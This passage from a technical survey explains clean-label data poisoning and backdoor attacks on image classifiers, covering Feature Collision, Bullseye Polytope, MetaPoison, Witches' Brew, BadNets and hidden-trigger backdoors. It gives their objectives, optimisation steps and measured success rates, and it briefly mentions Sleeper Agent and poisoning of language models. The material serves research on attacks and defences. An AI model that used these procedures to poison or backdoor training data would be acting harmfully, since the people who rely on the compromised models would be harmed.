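In arguing for Convex Polytope, Zhu and colleagues describe the Feature Collision baseline as the special case of their objective with all weights equal to $1/k$. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because the baseline pulls each poison separately towards the target. The centred triangle shows the difference, since it perfectly satisfies the equal-weight objective even though none of its poisons is close to the target.

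The convex hull of five poisons has at most four dimensions, while ResNet-18 has 512 features, so on an unfamiliar network the target will almost never lie exactly inside the hull. Centring can still help because, by the formula for $s(\phi(x^t))$, an attack that puts nearly all the weight on one poison depends on the victim fitting that poison. Equal weights spread this risk across the poisons, which is useful because the victim networks in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments classified only about 84% of the poisons as the attacker's class.

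To check that the gain came from centring and not just from fixing the weights in advance, *Bullseye Polytope* compares ten sets of fixed weights, from very unequal to equal. More equal weights generally did better, especially on victims with unfamiliar architectures. The measure of equality is the entropy $-\sum_j c_j \log_2 c_j$, which is 2.32 for five equal weights. The weights that Convex Polytope finds have an average entropy of about 1.70, close to that of three equal weights, so it makes little use of some of its five poisons.

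### What the Bullseye experiments found

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the frog and ship experiment with the same 500 images, five poisons, 50 targets and $\varepsilon = 25.5$. They also added a variant, BP-3x, that averages the features over three random dropout draws at each step, because a single draw made the optimisation unstable. The best-known figures belong to this variant:

| Victim's training on the poisons | Gain of BP-3x over Convex Polytope | Time per target, Convex Polytope | Time per target, BP-3x |
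|---|---|---|---|
| last layer only | 7.44 points | 1,002 minutes | 88 minutes |
| all layers (end-to-end) | 26.75 points | 1,180 minutes | 98 minutes |

BP-3x was therefore 11 to 12 times faster. Plain Bullseye Polytope was faster still, taking 47 minutes when the victim trained only the last layer, but its gain in end-to-end transfer learning was smaller (18.25 points).

Bullseye Polytope is clearly faster, but its gains in success rate are harder to interpret. The 7.44 points are an average over all stages of the attack, including early ones where Bullseye Polytope is ahead partly because it converges faster. In the end-to-end test, Aghakhani and colleagues stopped both attacks after 1,500 steps to save time, which may have hurt the slower one more. The advantage in success rate also disappeared when the surrogates and the victim's network were trained on entirely different CIFAR-10 images,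 with both attacks succeeding only 20–25% of the time.

Success also depends on the choice of classes. In shorter runs that covered all 90 pairs of classes, with five targets per pair and eight victim models, BP-3x succeeded 40.83% of the time. It succeeded in 59 of 360 attempts (16%) with "airplane" as the attacker's class and in 209 (58%) with "truck". A test on a single pair of classes can therefore overstate or understate an attack's overall success rate.

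Success also varies between target images. Xu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 test images by how strongly clean models favoured the correct class during training. They then attacked the highest-ranked (easy) and lowest-ranked (hard) images in transfer learning from CIFAR-100, with poisons making up 1% of the victim's images. Feature Collision succeeded on 1.2% of the easy images and 28.4% of the hard ones, while Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. Clean models classified all these images correctly at the end of training, so the attack still had to change the prediction. An average over random targets therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard images drawn.

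Bullseye Polytope's success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. With ten, Convex Polytope reached 51.25% but took 603 minutes, compared with 7 for Bullseye Polytope. Adding poisons to Bullseye Polytope didn't bring their mean any closer to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most failures happened because the victim's training data included ordinary frogs very close to the target, and more poisons are more likely to outnumber these frogs. The frogs can also help reveal the poisons, because the defence in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) looks for images whose neighbours have different labels.

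### Several views of the same object

A targeted attack on one photograph has limited practical value if the attacker cannot be sure which photograph the victim will classify. Someone who wants a camera to misclassify a particular car, for example, cannot choose the angle. Aghakhani and colleagues extended Bullseye Polytope to this case by replacing the target's features with the mean features of several photographs of the same object:

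$$\phi(x^t) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \phi(x^t_l)$$

They used photographs of 20 cars, taken every 3 to 4 degrees around each car, and shrank them to CIFAR-10's size. They kept the 14 cars that the clean networks recognised at least 90% of the time. They chose "frog" as the attacker's class rather than "ship" because the networks already tended to confuse some cars with ships, and those mistakes would have been counted as successful attacks.

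When the victim trained only the last layer, an attack built from five evenly spaced views around a car succeeded on 49.56% of the photographs it had not used. That is more than 16 points better than with a single view, and both used five poisons. The method centres the average view in the hull, which does not guarantee that each view lies there, so the attack will still fail from some angles. Even so, an attack that works on about half of new photographs of a car is a more realistic threat than one that works on a single known file.

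### When the victim's training changes the features

All three attacks become weaker when the victim also trains the earlier layers, because this changes the features the attacker used to make the poisons. Shafahi and colleagues examined this with one poison on their small CIFAR-10 network. The target was an airplane, and the attacker wanted it classified as a frog. In the original network, the poison and the target had nearly the same features. Fine-tuning the whole network moved the poison's features back among those of the frogs, while the target's stayed among those of the airplanes and the decision boundary in the last layer hardly moved.

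The collision relies on a flaw in the earlier layers, which compute airplane features for a picture of a frog after small changes to its pixels. A poison is therefore an adversarial example with its correct label, and training on it end to end teaches the network to correct that flaw, which works against the attack. Shafahi and colleagues note the similarity to adversarial training, a defence that trains networks on such examples to make them more robust.

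They got around this with more poisons and a faint overlay of the target, which they call a watermark. Each base image becomes

$$x \leftarrow \gamma\, x^t + (1-\gamma)\, x$$

with an opacity $\gamma$ of 20% or 30%, before the collision step. The network can no longer separate the poisons from the target easily, since they share real visual content. With 50 poisons from 50 different base images, the attack made the network classify birds as dogs in about 60% of trials. The boundary again stayed almost still, but this time the poisons dragged the target's features into the attacker's class. Success was 70% on the 50 airplanes that the network classified least confidently and 53% on random ones. When Shafahi and colleagues removed the collision step, the variety of base images or the watermark, the attack no longer worked reliably.

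Convex Polytope had the same problem. When it used only the last layer's features for the hull, it almost never succeeded against victims that fine-tuned the whole network. It failed every time against ResNet-50, which was among the surrogates. Zhu and colleagues explain that all the poisons come from one class, so a network that generalises well can learn to tell them from the target. They then applied the objective to several layers at once, summing the losses. This raised success above 60% on the four architectures shared with the surrogates, but the attack still had great difficulty with GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the others. Bullseye Polytope uses the same multi-layer method for end-to-end transfer learning, and it also failed on GoogLeNet.

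These partial successes depended on light fine-tuning. The victims fine-tuned on 500 images with a step size of 0.0001, so their models' features probably stayed close to the original ones. A victim who trains from scratch has no earlier feature space for the attacker to study, so attacking one requires a different objective, which the next section describes.

### Whether a poison with ε = 25.5 is still clean-label

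The Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope experiments allow every colour value to change by up to a tenth of the full range in either direction. Zhu and colleagues chose this bound so that the changes would not be "immediately perceptible". Schwarzschild and colleagues disagree, showing an airplane image that Convex Polytope made extremely noisy and a cat image that Feature Collision, without a pixel bound, made unrecognisable. Aghakhani and colleagues concede that their own poisons contain noticeable noise.

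Results from human inspection are more mixed. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick out clean images from poisoned CIFAR-10 data. People did about as well as random selection against attacks that alter images but not labels, a group that includes Feature Collision. According to Han and colleagues' summary of the study, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of these poisons. The result combines several attacks, however, so it does not establish what people would notice at a perturbation of 25.5.

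No study of human inspection here tests that bound directly, but research on other attacks suggests that the visibility of a change depends on its pattern as well as its size. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looked for alterations in images designed to mislead models that describe pictures. They flagged 27.4% of the altered images at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 42% at $\varepsilon = 16$. When participants compared four attack methods, all at $\varepsilon = 16$, they picked out 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from another.

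An annotator who sees a noisy ship will still label it "ship", so a Convex Polytope poison at $\varepsilon = 25.5$ can look odd and still meet the definition of a clean-label attack. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) gives some direct evidence for a smaller bound, $\varepsilon = 8$, by using feature collision against models that learn from people's choices between two generated images. In a small blind test, annotators chose the image that the attacker wanted them to prefer in about 92% of pairs. The unrecognisable cat does not meet even the clean-label definition, because nobody could label it correctly from the picture.

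The stronger claim that poisons pass inspection unnoticed is hard to defend at a perturbation bound of 25.5. A victim in these experiments has only 50 images per class, and five of the ship images are poisons. A person could look through all 50 in a minute. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that automated checks may matter more than human ones in practice, but they still chose a bound of 8 for their benchmark.

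The results of Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that Bullseye Polytope never needed the larger bound:

| Bound ε | 2.55 | 7.65 | 12.75 | 25.5 | 51 | 76.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of Bullseye Polytope | 4.5% | 33% | 40.4% | 42.5% | 39.75% | 43.25% |

Raising the perturbation limit beyond about 13 barely improved the attack, because most of the remaining failures came from ordinary frog images close to the target. At a limit of 7.65, the attack succeeded more than three-quarters as often as at 25.5, with much less visible distortion.

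## Gradient matching and the Witches' Brew attack

When the victim trains from scratch, a feature-space attack has no fixed features to target. In MetaPoison's test with dog poisons and bird targets, feature-collision poisons never succeeded against such victims at any poison budget.

Two attacks from 2020 work with the victim's training steps instead of its features. MetaPoison calculates how the poisons would change the next few steps. Witches' Brew uses gradient matching, which gives the poisons the same gradient direction as a mislabelled copy of the target. Both are designed to lower the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the target image when it is labelled as the attacker's class.

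### MetaPoison: calculating two steps ahead

MetaPoison approximates the nested optimisation problem by differentiating through a very short piece of training. The attacker copies the weights $\theta_0$ of a surrogate, trains the copy for two steps on data that include the poisons $X$, and then changes the poisons to lower the attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ at the end:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X, \theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(X, \theta_1), \qquad X \leftarrow X - \beta\, \nabla_X \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

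Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The poisons affect $\theta_2$ through both training steps, so differentiating through them shows how changing each colour value would affect the attacker's loss.

Two steps are far fewer than the 80,000 or so that each victim takes in these experiments. MetaPoison argues that most of the useful gradient comes from the first steps, while later ones add numerical error. An exact calculation for one long run would also fit the poisons to that run's random initialization, which will differ from the victim's.

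Even with two steps, poisons made on a single surrogate worked only for that network's weights at that point in training. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates, each at a different epoch, and averages the attacker's loss over them. After each of the 60 changes to the poisons, every surrogate trains for one more epoch, and any surrogate that reaches the last epoch restarts from new random weights.

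Geiping and colleagues worked out the cost. For each surrogate and each change to the poisons, MetaPoison needs two look-ahead steps and one ordinary step, and repeats each until it has covered the whole dataset. Counting every step twice, to allow for the differentiation, gives

$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640 \text{ epochs}$$

Training the surrogates to their starting points adds a few hundred more, for a total of roughly 8,900. MetaPoison reports a much lower count of 5,760 passes per poison, compared with 12,000 for Feature Collision, but that count leaves out the clean images, which each look-ahead step also has to process.

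MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, $\varepsilon = 8$ and a slight additional shift in colours, it succeeded in 40–90% of trials, depending on the network and the pair of classes. On ResNet20, it made the victim networks classify birds as dogs in 72% of trials. Success fell most sharply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%. The victim networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and without the random crops and flips that most practitioners use. Adding the crops and flips lowered the success rate somewhat. With a budget of 0.5%, MetaPoison also succeeded in more than 15% of 20 runs on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training method.

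MetaPoison's poisons also work differently from feature collisions. When a victim fine-tuned an existing network on them, their features did not match the target's, yet training still moved the target across the decision boundary. About 25 poisons were enough for a 100% success rate, without the faint overlay of the target that Feature Collision needed.

### The gradient that the poisons imitate

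If the attacker could add the frog photograph to the training set with the label "plane", each training step on it would lower the attacker's loss. Write $g(x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss on an image $x$ with the label $y$ at the victim's current weights $\theta$, so that this step uses $g(x^t, y^{\text{adv}})$. A clean-label attacker cannot add the mislabelled image, but can look for $P$ poisons $p_1, \dots, p_P$, all correctly labelled planes, with nearly the same average gradient:

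$$g(x^t,\, y^{\text{adv}}) \approx \frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} g(p_i,\, y^{\text{adv}})$$

If this held for all the weights $\theta$ that the victim passes through, training on the poisons would change the network in the same way as training on the mislabelled frog. The poisons would not have to look like the frog or share its features.

The length of a gradient varies greatly during training, so Geiping and colleagues consider it infeasible to match the two sides at every stage. They match only the direction. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient of the mislabelled target and $g_p$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients, Witches' Brew minimises

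$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Each gradient has one entry per weight, so the objective covers every layer. Feature Collision uses only the output of the second-to-last layer.

### How Witches' Brew makes the poisons

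The attacker first trains a surrogate on clean data, or downloads one, and keeps its weights fixed. The attacker then picks the base images, for example 500 planes, and adds random noise within the bound $\varepsilon$. From there the attack repeats the following steps 250 times:

1. Shift and crop each poison at random, and flip some of them, to imitate the victim's data augmentation.
2. Compute the gradients of the target and the poisons on the surrogate, and from them the objective $\mathcal{B}$.
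3. Differentiate $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to the poisons' colour values, working back through the shifts, crops and flips.
4. Take a step with signed Adam. Adam is a common optimiser that averages recent gradients, and the signed version uses only whether each colour value should go up or down, so all values move by the same amount.
5. Project the poisons back within the bound by clipping every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the base image.

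The attacker runs the procedure from eight random starts and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. The attacker can also average the objective over an ensemble of surrogates trained from different random initializations, which helps the poisons transfer but requires training each surrogate.

Each step processes only the poisons. With 500 poisons, 250 steps and 8 starts, the attack makes a million passes, as many as 20 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. Counting each pass twice, as in the MetaPoison estimate, gives 40 epochs, and training the surrogate takes another 40. The total of 80 epochs is about a hundredth of MetaPoison's, but well above the figure of roughly one epoch that Geiping and colleagues give. Their figure fits larger datasets better because the poisons are a smaller share of them.

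### Why matching the direction can work

Consider a network with only two weights. Suppose the mislabelled frog has the gradient (3, 4) and the poisons together have (4, 3). Both have length 5, so their cosine is

$$\frac{3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 3}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.96$$

A training step of size 0.01 that fits the poisons changes the weights by −0.04 and −0.03. To a first approximation, this changes the attacker's loss by $3 \times (-0.04) + 4 \times (-0.03) = -0.24$, even though the victim never trains on the frog image.

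Clean images can have the opposite effect. A clean gradient of (0, −1) has a cosine of −0.8 with the frog's, and a step that fits the clean images raises the attacker's loss by 0.04. The balance between the two matters because the poisons are only 1% of the data. If all the images had gradients like these, the average would be 99% clean, and its dot product with (3, 4) would be

$$0.99 \times (-4) + 0.01 \times 24 = -3.72$$

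The attacker's loss would then rise unless the poisons' gradient were about 17 times as long. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so (40, 30) scores the same 0.96 as (4, 3). In real training, the clean gradient shrinks as the network learns to classify the clean images, which gives the poisons more influence, but the objective does not guarantee that this will be enough.

Geiping and colleagues state the condition in a proposition about ordinary gradient descent. Let $\gamma_k$ be the angle at step $k$ between the gradient of the attacker's loss and the gradient of the whole training loss, including the clean images. Assume that the gradient of the attacker's loss changes by at most $\kappa$ times the distance that the weights move. After a step of size $\alpha_k$,

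$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1}) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k) - \alpha_k \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\| \, \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\| \cos\gamma_k + \alpha_k^2 \kappa \|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2$$

The middle term is the gain from alignment, and the last one limits how much the curvature of the loss can undo it. The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever

$$\alpha_k \kappa < \cos\gamma_k \, \frac{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|}$$

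The published proposition inverts the ratio of the two lengths, but its proof leads to the form given here. If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number after some step, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. The victim then ends at a stationary point of that loss, where small changes to the weights have almost no effect on it. The attacker's loss may still be high at that point, so the proposition does not guarantee that the prediction will change. It also assumes gradient descent on the full dataset, whereas real victims use random batches and momentum.

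The attack's strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training. Witches' Brew maximises alignment only for the weights of the finished surrogate, but the victim model passes through thousands of other sets of weights. To check whether alignment carries over, Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and one on poisoned data, and measured the cosine similarity between the attacker's gradient and each batch's gradient, averaged over each epoch. Both models started with positive values. The clean model's average then turned negative, so ordinary training was making it less likely to classify the frog as "plane", while the poisoned model's stayed positive until the end.

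The measurement supports the explanation, but it comes from one pair of networks. It also shows only averages, while the proposition requires alignment at every step after some point. With a 1% budget and batches of 128 images, more than a quarter of batches contain no poison, so the attacker's loss probably rises on many individual steps even when the attack succeeds.

### The original CIFAR-10 results

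Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random, each with its own target image, attacker's class and base images. They made one set of poisons per case and trained eight new victim networks on it, so each success rate comes from 80 networks. These networks trained for 40 epochs with random crops and flips, momentum and weight decay. They had tuned the attack on a different set of random cases.

To compare objectives, they kept the rest of the procedure the same and replaced the gradient-matching objective with those of Bullseye Polytope and Feature Collision. For MetaPoison they ran the original program. All attacks had a 1% budget:

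| Victim | Gradient matching | MetaPoison | Bullseye objective | Feature Collision objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ε = 16 | 90% | 42.5% | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| 6-layer network, ε = 32 | 86.25% | 35% (ε = 16) | 78.75% | 52.5% |

The feature-space objectives failed almost completely on ResNet-18 but did quite well on the small network, so training from scratch does not always defeat them. A larger perturbation bound and a shallower network may both have helped. The comparison with MetaPoison is less fair because that attack was tuned for $\varepsilon = 8$ with an added colour shift. On the small network it did worse at $\varepsilon = 32$ than at 16, so the table shows the result for 16.

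Witches' Brew's 90% success rate on ResNet-18 has a standard error of about 4 points, and MetaPoison's 42.5% has a standard error of about 8, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The simplest version of Witches' Brew lowered clean accuracy by only about 0.1 points, from 92.25% to 92.12%.

In further experiments on ResNet-18 at $\varepsilon = 16$, the attack succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim used data augmentation. Success fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it, and recovered to 91.25% when the attacker included the same random shifts and flips in the optimisation. A small shift can evidently spoil the perturbations unless the attacker prepares for it. An ensemble of eight surrogates without augmentation reached 78.75%, although it is unclear whether the victims in that test used augmentation.

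Shortening the optimisation from 250 steps to 50 also lowered the success rate, to 40%. Matching gradients by squared distance instead of cosine similarity gave 61.25%, but squared distance worked better for versions of ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual width or less. When the same 500 poisons had to serve several unrelated targets, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and about 36% with four.

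### How well the success rate holds up

The 90% figure comes from a short training run and ten targets. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, trained victim models for 160 epochs and measured 72.9% for the same attack, also with a 1% budget and $\varepsilon = 16$. They attribute the difference to the longer training. The rate fell to 35.4% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 10.3% at $\varepsilon = 4$. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a success rate of 35% over 100 tests on CIFAR-10. Researchers still use gradient matching as a representative targeted attack on models trained from scratch, and Han and colleagues tested their defence against it in 2026.

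Success also varies widely between targets. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching on 100 airplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set, once for each of the nine other classes, and trained eight victim models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded on all eight victims, while 17.44% succeeded on fewer than 40% of their victims.

Xu and colleagues then reused their ranking of images by how consistently clean networks classify them correctly during training. Gradient matching had a success rate of 47.28% on the 50 most consistent airplanes and 93.83% on the 50 least consistent. This gap may exaggerate the attack's effect, because clean networks often misclassify the least consistent images anyway. Across all ten classes, the clean network already predicted the attacker's class in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and class, which Xu and colleagues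 removed from a later analysis. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, consistency had a correlation of only −0.14 with the attack's success, so it predicts little about a typical target.

The differences between target images are clearer at small budgets. With dogs as targets, attacks with a 1% budget succeeded in 96.3% of attempts against the most consistently classified images and 98.8% against the least consistent. With a 0.1% budget, or 50 poisons, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%.

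Xu and colleagues also propose a measure of vulnerability that depends on the attacker's class. They take the gradient of a clean network's loss on the mislabelled target, which is the gradient that Witches' Brew imitates, and find the smallest single step along it that makes the network predict the attacker's class. For targets from most of the ten classes, the attacker's class with the highest success rate needed a shorter step on average than the one with the lowest. The measure needs only a trained network, so a defender could use it to find vulnerable images without running an attack.

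### Later attacks on from-scratch training

Later attacks mostly keep the gradient-matching objective and improve one of its weak points. One is its reliance on a single surrogate, whose weights the victim will not share. He and colleagues make the poisons work for the worst model near the surrogate. Before computing the target's gradient, they move the surrogate's weights $\theta$ a short distance in the direction that raises the attacker's loss:

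$$\hat{v} = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|}$$

with $\rho = 0.05$, and then match the poisons to the gradient at $\theta + \hat{v}$. This takes little extra computation, whereas an ensemble needs several trained networks. With a 1% budget, the success rate rose from 72.9% to 80.1% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and from 35.4% to 48.4% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The first gain is only about one and a half standard errors, while the second is about three. The method also helped when the victim had a different architecture from the surrogate, but the drop from one architecture to another remained. For VGG11 victims, success went from 42.9% to 47.6%.

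In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) multiply the cosine loss by the squared distance between the two gradients, so that the poison gradients gain length as well as the right direction. They point out that clean-label poisons start with short gradients because the network already classifies them correctly, while the mislabelled target has a long one. Optimising the cosine alone may therefore leave the poison gradients too short to outweigh those of the clean images, as in the two-weight example.

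The tests used photographs of cars taken from many angles. Poisons that Witches' Brew made from one view generally worked only on views close to it. The new objective raised attack success on these cars by an average of 19.49 points across four networks trained on CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues had found that distance alone works worse than the cosine on ResNet-18, so the gain appears to need both the distance and the cosine.

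The choice of base images also affects how well the attack works. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) start from synthetic images instead of randomly chosen training images. They generate them with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and steer it weakly towards a low gradient-matching loss and more strongly towards the attacker's class. They then run Witches' Brew on these images and keep only the best poisons. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 16$, 50 such poisons succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 20% for ordinary Witches' Brew. With 25 poisons, the rates were 30% and 0%. These rates are all multiples of 10%, so each is probably based on only about ten trials and is very uncertain.

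The perturbation bound $\varepsilon$ also has a different meaning here, because it limits the change from a generated picture that the attacker has already shaped. The generated pictures often share the target's colours. Souri and colleagues asked people to label 500 of them without the added perturbations, and the answers matched the intended class 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 images. The attack therefore satisfies the clean-label definition, but it requires the attacker to train a diffusion model on all or much of the victim's dataset and generate many more poisons than the attack uses.

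Sleeper Agent uses the same gradient-matching objective to create a backdoor, replacing the single target image with images that contain a trigger.

Other researchers have used alternatives to gradient matching. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes Infusion, an attack that chooses and perturbs training examples using influence functions, which estimate how changing one training example would alter the trained model. Infusion changes behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects weaken with longer training on transformers and language models. Engstrom and colleagues used their exact calculation to lower overall accuracy, so their results do not show whether an exact gradient would beat gradient matching on a single target image.

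## Backdoors with correct labels: Clean-Label Backdoor, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent

Witches' Brew targets one chosen image, whereas a backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger. The earliest backdoor attacks added mislabelled images with a visible patch to the training data, and these images were easy to spot. Later attacks first removed the wrong labels, then the visible patch.

### BadNets: a patch and a wrong label

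In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied an attacker who trains a network for a customer. The customer specifies the architecture and accepts the finished weights if the network does well on a private set of test images. The attacker may change the data, the step size or the batch size, or even set the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues mainly changed the data. They copied random training images, stamped a trigger on the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

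Gu and colleagues first attacked classifiers of handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in these images. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a wrong one. The networks failed to predict the attacker's digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and their error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector for US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with this trigger as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The customer's test images contain no trigger, so checking accuracy on them cannot reveal the backdoor.

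In some of the digit experiments, the training error converged only after Gu and colleagues changed settings such as the step size, which someone who only supplies images cannot do. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) planted backdoors by adding a small number of poisons to the training set, with success rates above 90%. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisons among the 50,000 training images were enough for the attack to work.

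To show how easily a victim could find these poisons, they trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and measured its loss on every image in a training set with 100 poisons. A frog labeled "plane" usually has a high loss. The 300 images with the highest loss contained about 20 poisons, whereas 300 random images would contain 0.6 on average.

### Clean-Label Backdoor: making the picture harder to learn

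The simplest way to avoid wrong labels is to stamp the patch only on images that already belong to the attacker's class. When Turner and colleagues tried this, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with the patch on 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images.

The cross-entropy loss explains why. If the network assigns the probability $q$ to an image's label $y$, the loss changes with the score $s_y$ of that label at the rate

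$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_y} = q - 1$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of an image's label is −0.01 for a patched plane that the network already recognises with 99% probability. For an image whose label has a probability of 5%, it is −0.95, which is 95 times as large in magnitude. Once the network recognises the patched planes, training on them therefore does little to make it associate the patch with the plane class.

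Clean-Label Backdoor therefore makes the planes harder to recognise before adding the patch. Write $T(x)$ for an image $x$ with the trigger stamped on it. For each base image $x$ from the attacker's class, the attacker computes

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x', \theta),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

and uses $T(x_{\text{adv}})$ as the poison. The weights $\theta$ belong to a surrogate. The label $y^{\text{adv}}$ is the correct one here, because the base image really is a plane, so maximising the loss makes the picture look less like a plane to the surrogate. This is the calculation behind an ordinary adversarial example, except that the altered picture goes into the training set. A victim network that cannot easily fit the poison from its content can still reach a low loss by learning that the patch means "plane".

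The surrogate is an adversarially trained network. Large perturbations against such a network tend to add visible features of another class, which helps the attack. The main experiments limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 300 instead of limiting each colour value. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, this is a change of $300/\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.4$ per value, although single values can change by much more. Turner and colleagues chose this limit because every image they inspected still matched its label. The limit does not cover the trigger, a black-and-white pattern that replaces a 3 by 3 block of pixels.

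With 75 poisons, this attack exceeded a 50% success rate for half of the classes when the victim did not use data augmentation. Clean accuracy did not drop unless the attacker poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. In that case, the network relied entirely on the patch to recognise that class and misclassified its clean test images.

To check the explanation, Turner and colleagues measured the loss on 300 poisoned images throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss with the trigger was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but without the trigger it stayed high to the end of training. The network had therefore learned to classify these images by the trigger rather than by their content.

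They also tried making the base images harder to classify with a generative network, trained to produce realistic pictures, that moved each image part of the way towards an image of another class. This worked less well than adversarial perturbations. Turner and colleagues suggest that it leaves a blurry picture with few clear features, so a weak association with the patch is enough to classify it, but not to override the clear features of a real frog at test time. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to predict "plane" despite them. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. A little noise on the base images typically strengthened the attack, while heavy noise, which wipes out the features, weakened it.

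### Augmentation, faint triggers and the choice of class

Random crops and flips move the patch or cut part of it off, so a trigger in one corner became essentially useless when the victim trained with them. Turner and colleagues therefore copied the pattern into all four corners, mirrored so that flipping the image leaves the patterns unchanged. With this trigger, augmentation even raised the attack's success rate. The researchers conjecture that augmentation makes the ordinary task harder, which makes the patch a more useful shortcut.

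They also made the trigger fainter, adding or subtracting 16 from the colour values under the pattern instead of replacing them. The attack then needed at least 300 poisons. But the attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time, since the victim will not see it during training. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the full black-and-white pattern succeeded on nearly all, even though the network had trained only on the faint one.

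Clean-Label Backdoor is meant for victims who train from scratch, so the attacker needs no access to their weights. Most experiments assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure and has similar data. Turner and colleagues also tested an attacker with a different architecture (VGG) and 50,000 images from another dataset with the same ten classes. This attack was weaker but still worked much better than adding patches to unaltered plane images.

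The success rate depends heavily on the attacker's class. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) reports attacks on an undefended variant of ResNet-18, with 500 poisons and a limit on the change to each colour value. The median success rate over three runs was 52.9% when the attacker's class was "bird", 32.6% for "horse" and 14.4% for "deer", but less than 4% for "airplane" and "truck". With 1,000 poisons, "airplane" rose to 51.3%, while "deer" fell to 4.1%. More poisons should not make an attack weaker, so these medians are probably very noisy.

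Results from other re-tests vary just as widely. Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 23.12% with 500 poisons, while *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) reported 99.92% with half of the attacker's class poisoned.

### Hidden Trigger Backdoor: keeping the patch out of the training data

Clean-Label Backdoor puts its trigger in the training images, so a victim who notices the same pattern in several of them can find the other poisons and learn what to look for at test time. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) keeps the trigger patch out of the training data.

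Their method extends Feature Collision, which gives a poison nearly the same features as the target image. Here each poison imitates the features of a frog photograph with the patch on it, while its colour values stay close to those of a plane. The frogs are the source class, meaning the class whose images the attacker wants to have misclassified once they carry the trigger. With base images $x_1, \dots, x_K$ from the attacker's class and images $s_1, \dots, s_K$ from the source class, the attacker solves

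$$\min_{p_1, \dots, p_K} \; \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big\| \phi(p_j) - \phi\big(T(s_{a(j)})\big) \big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p_j - x_j\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

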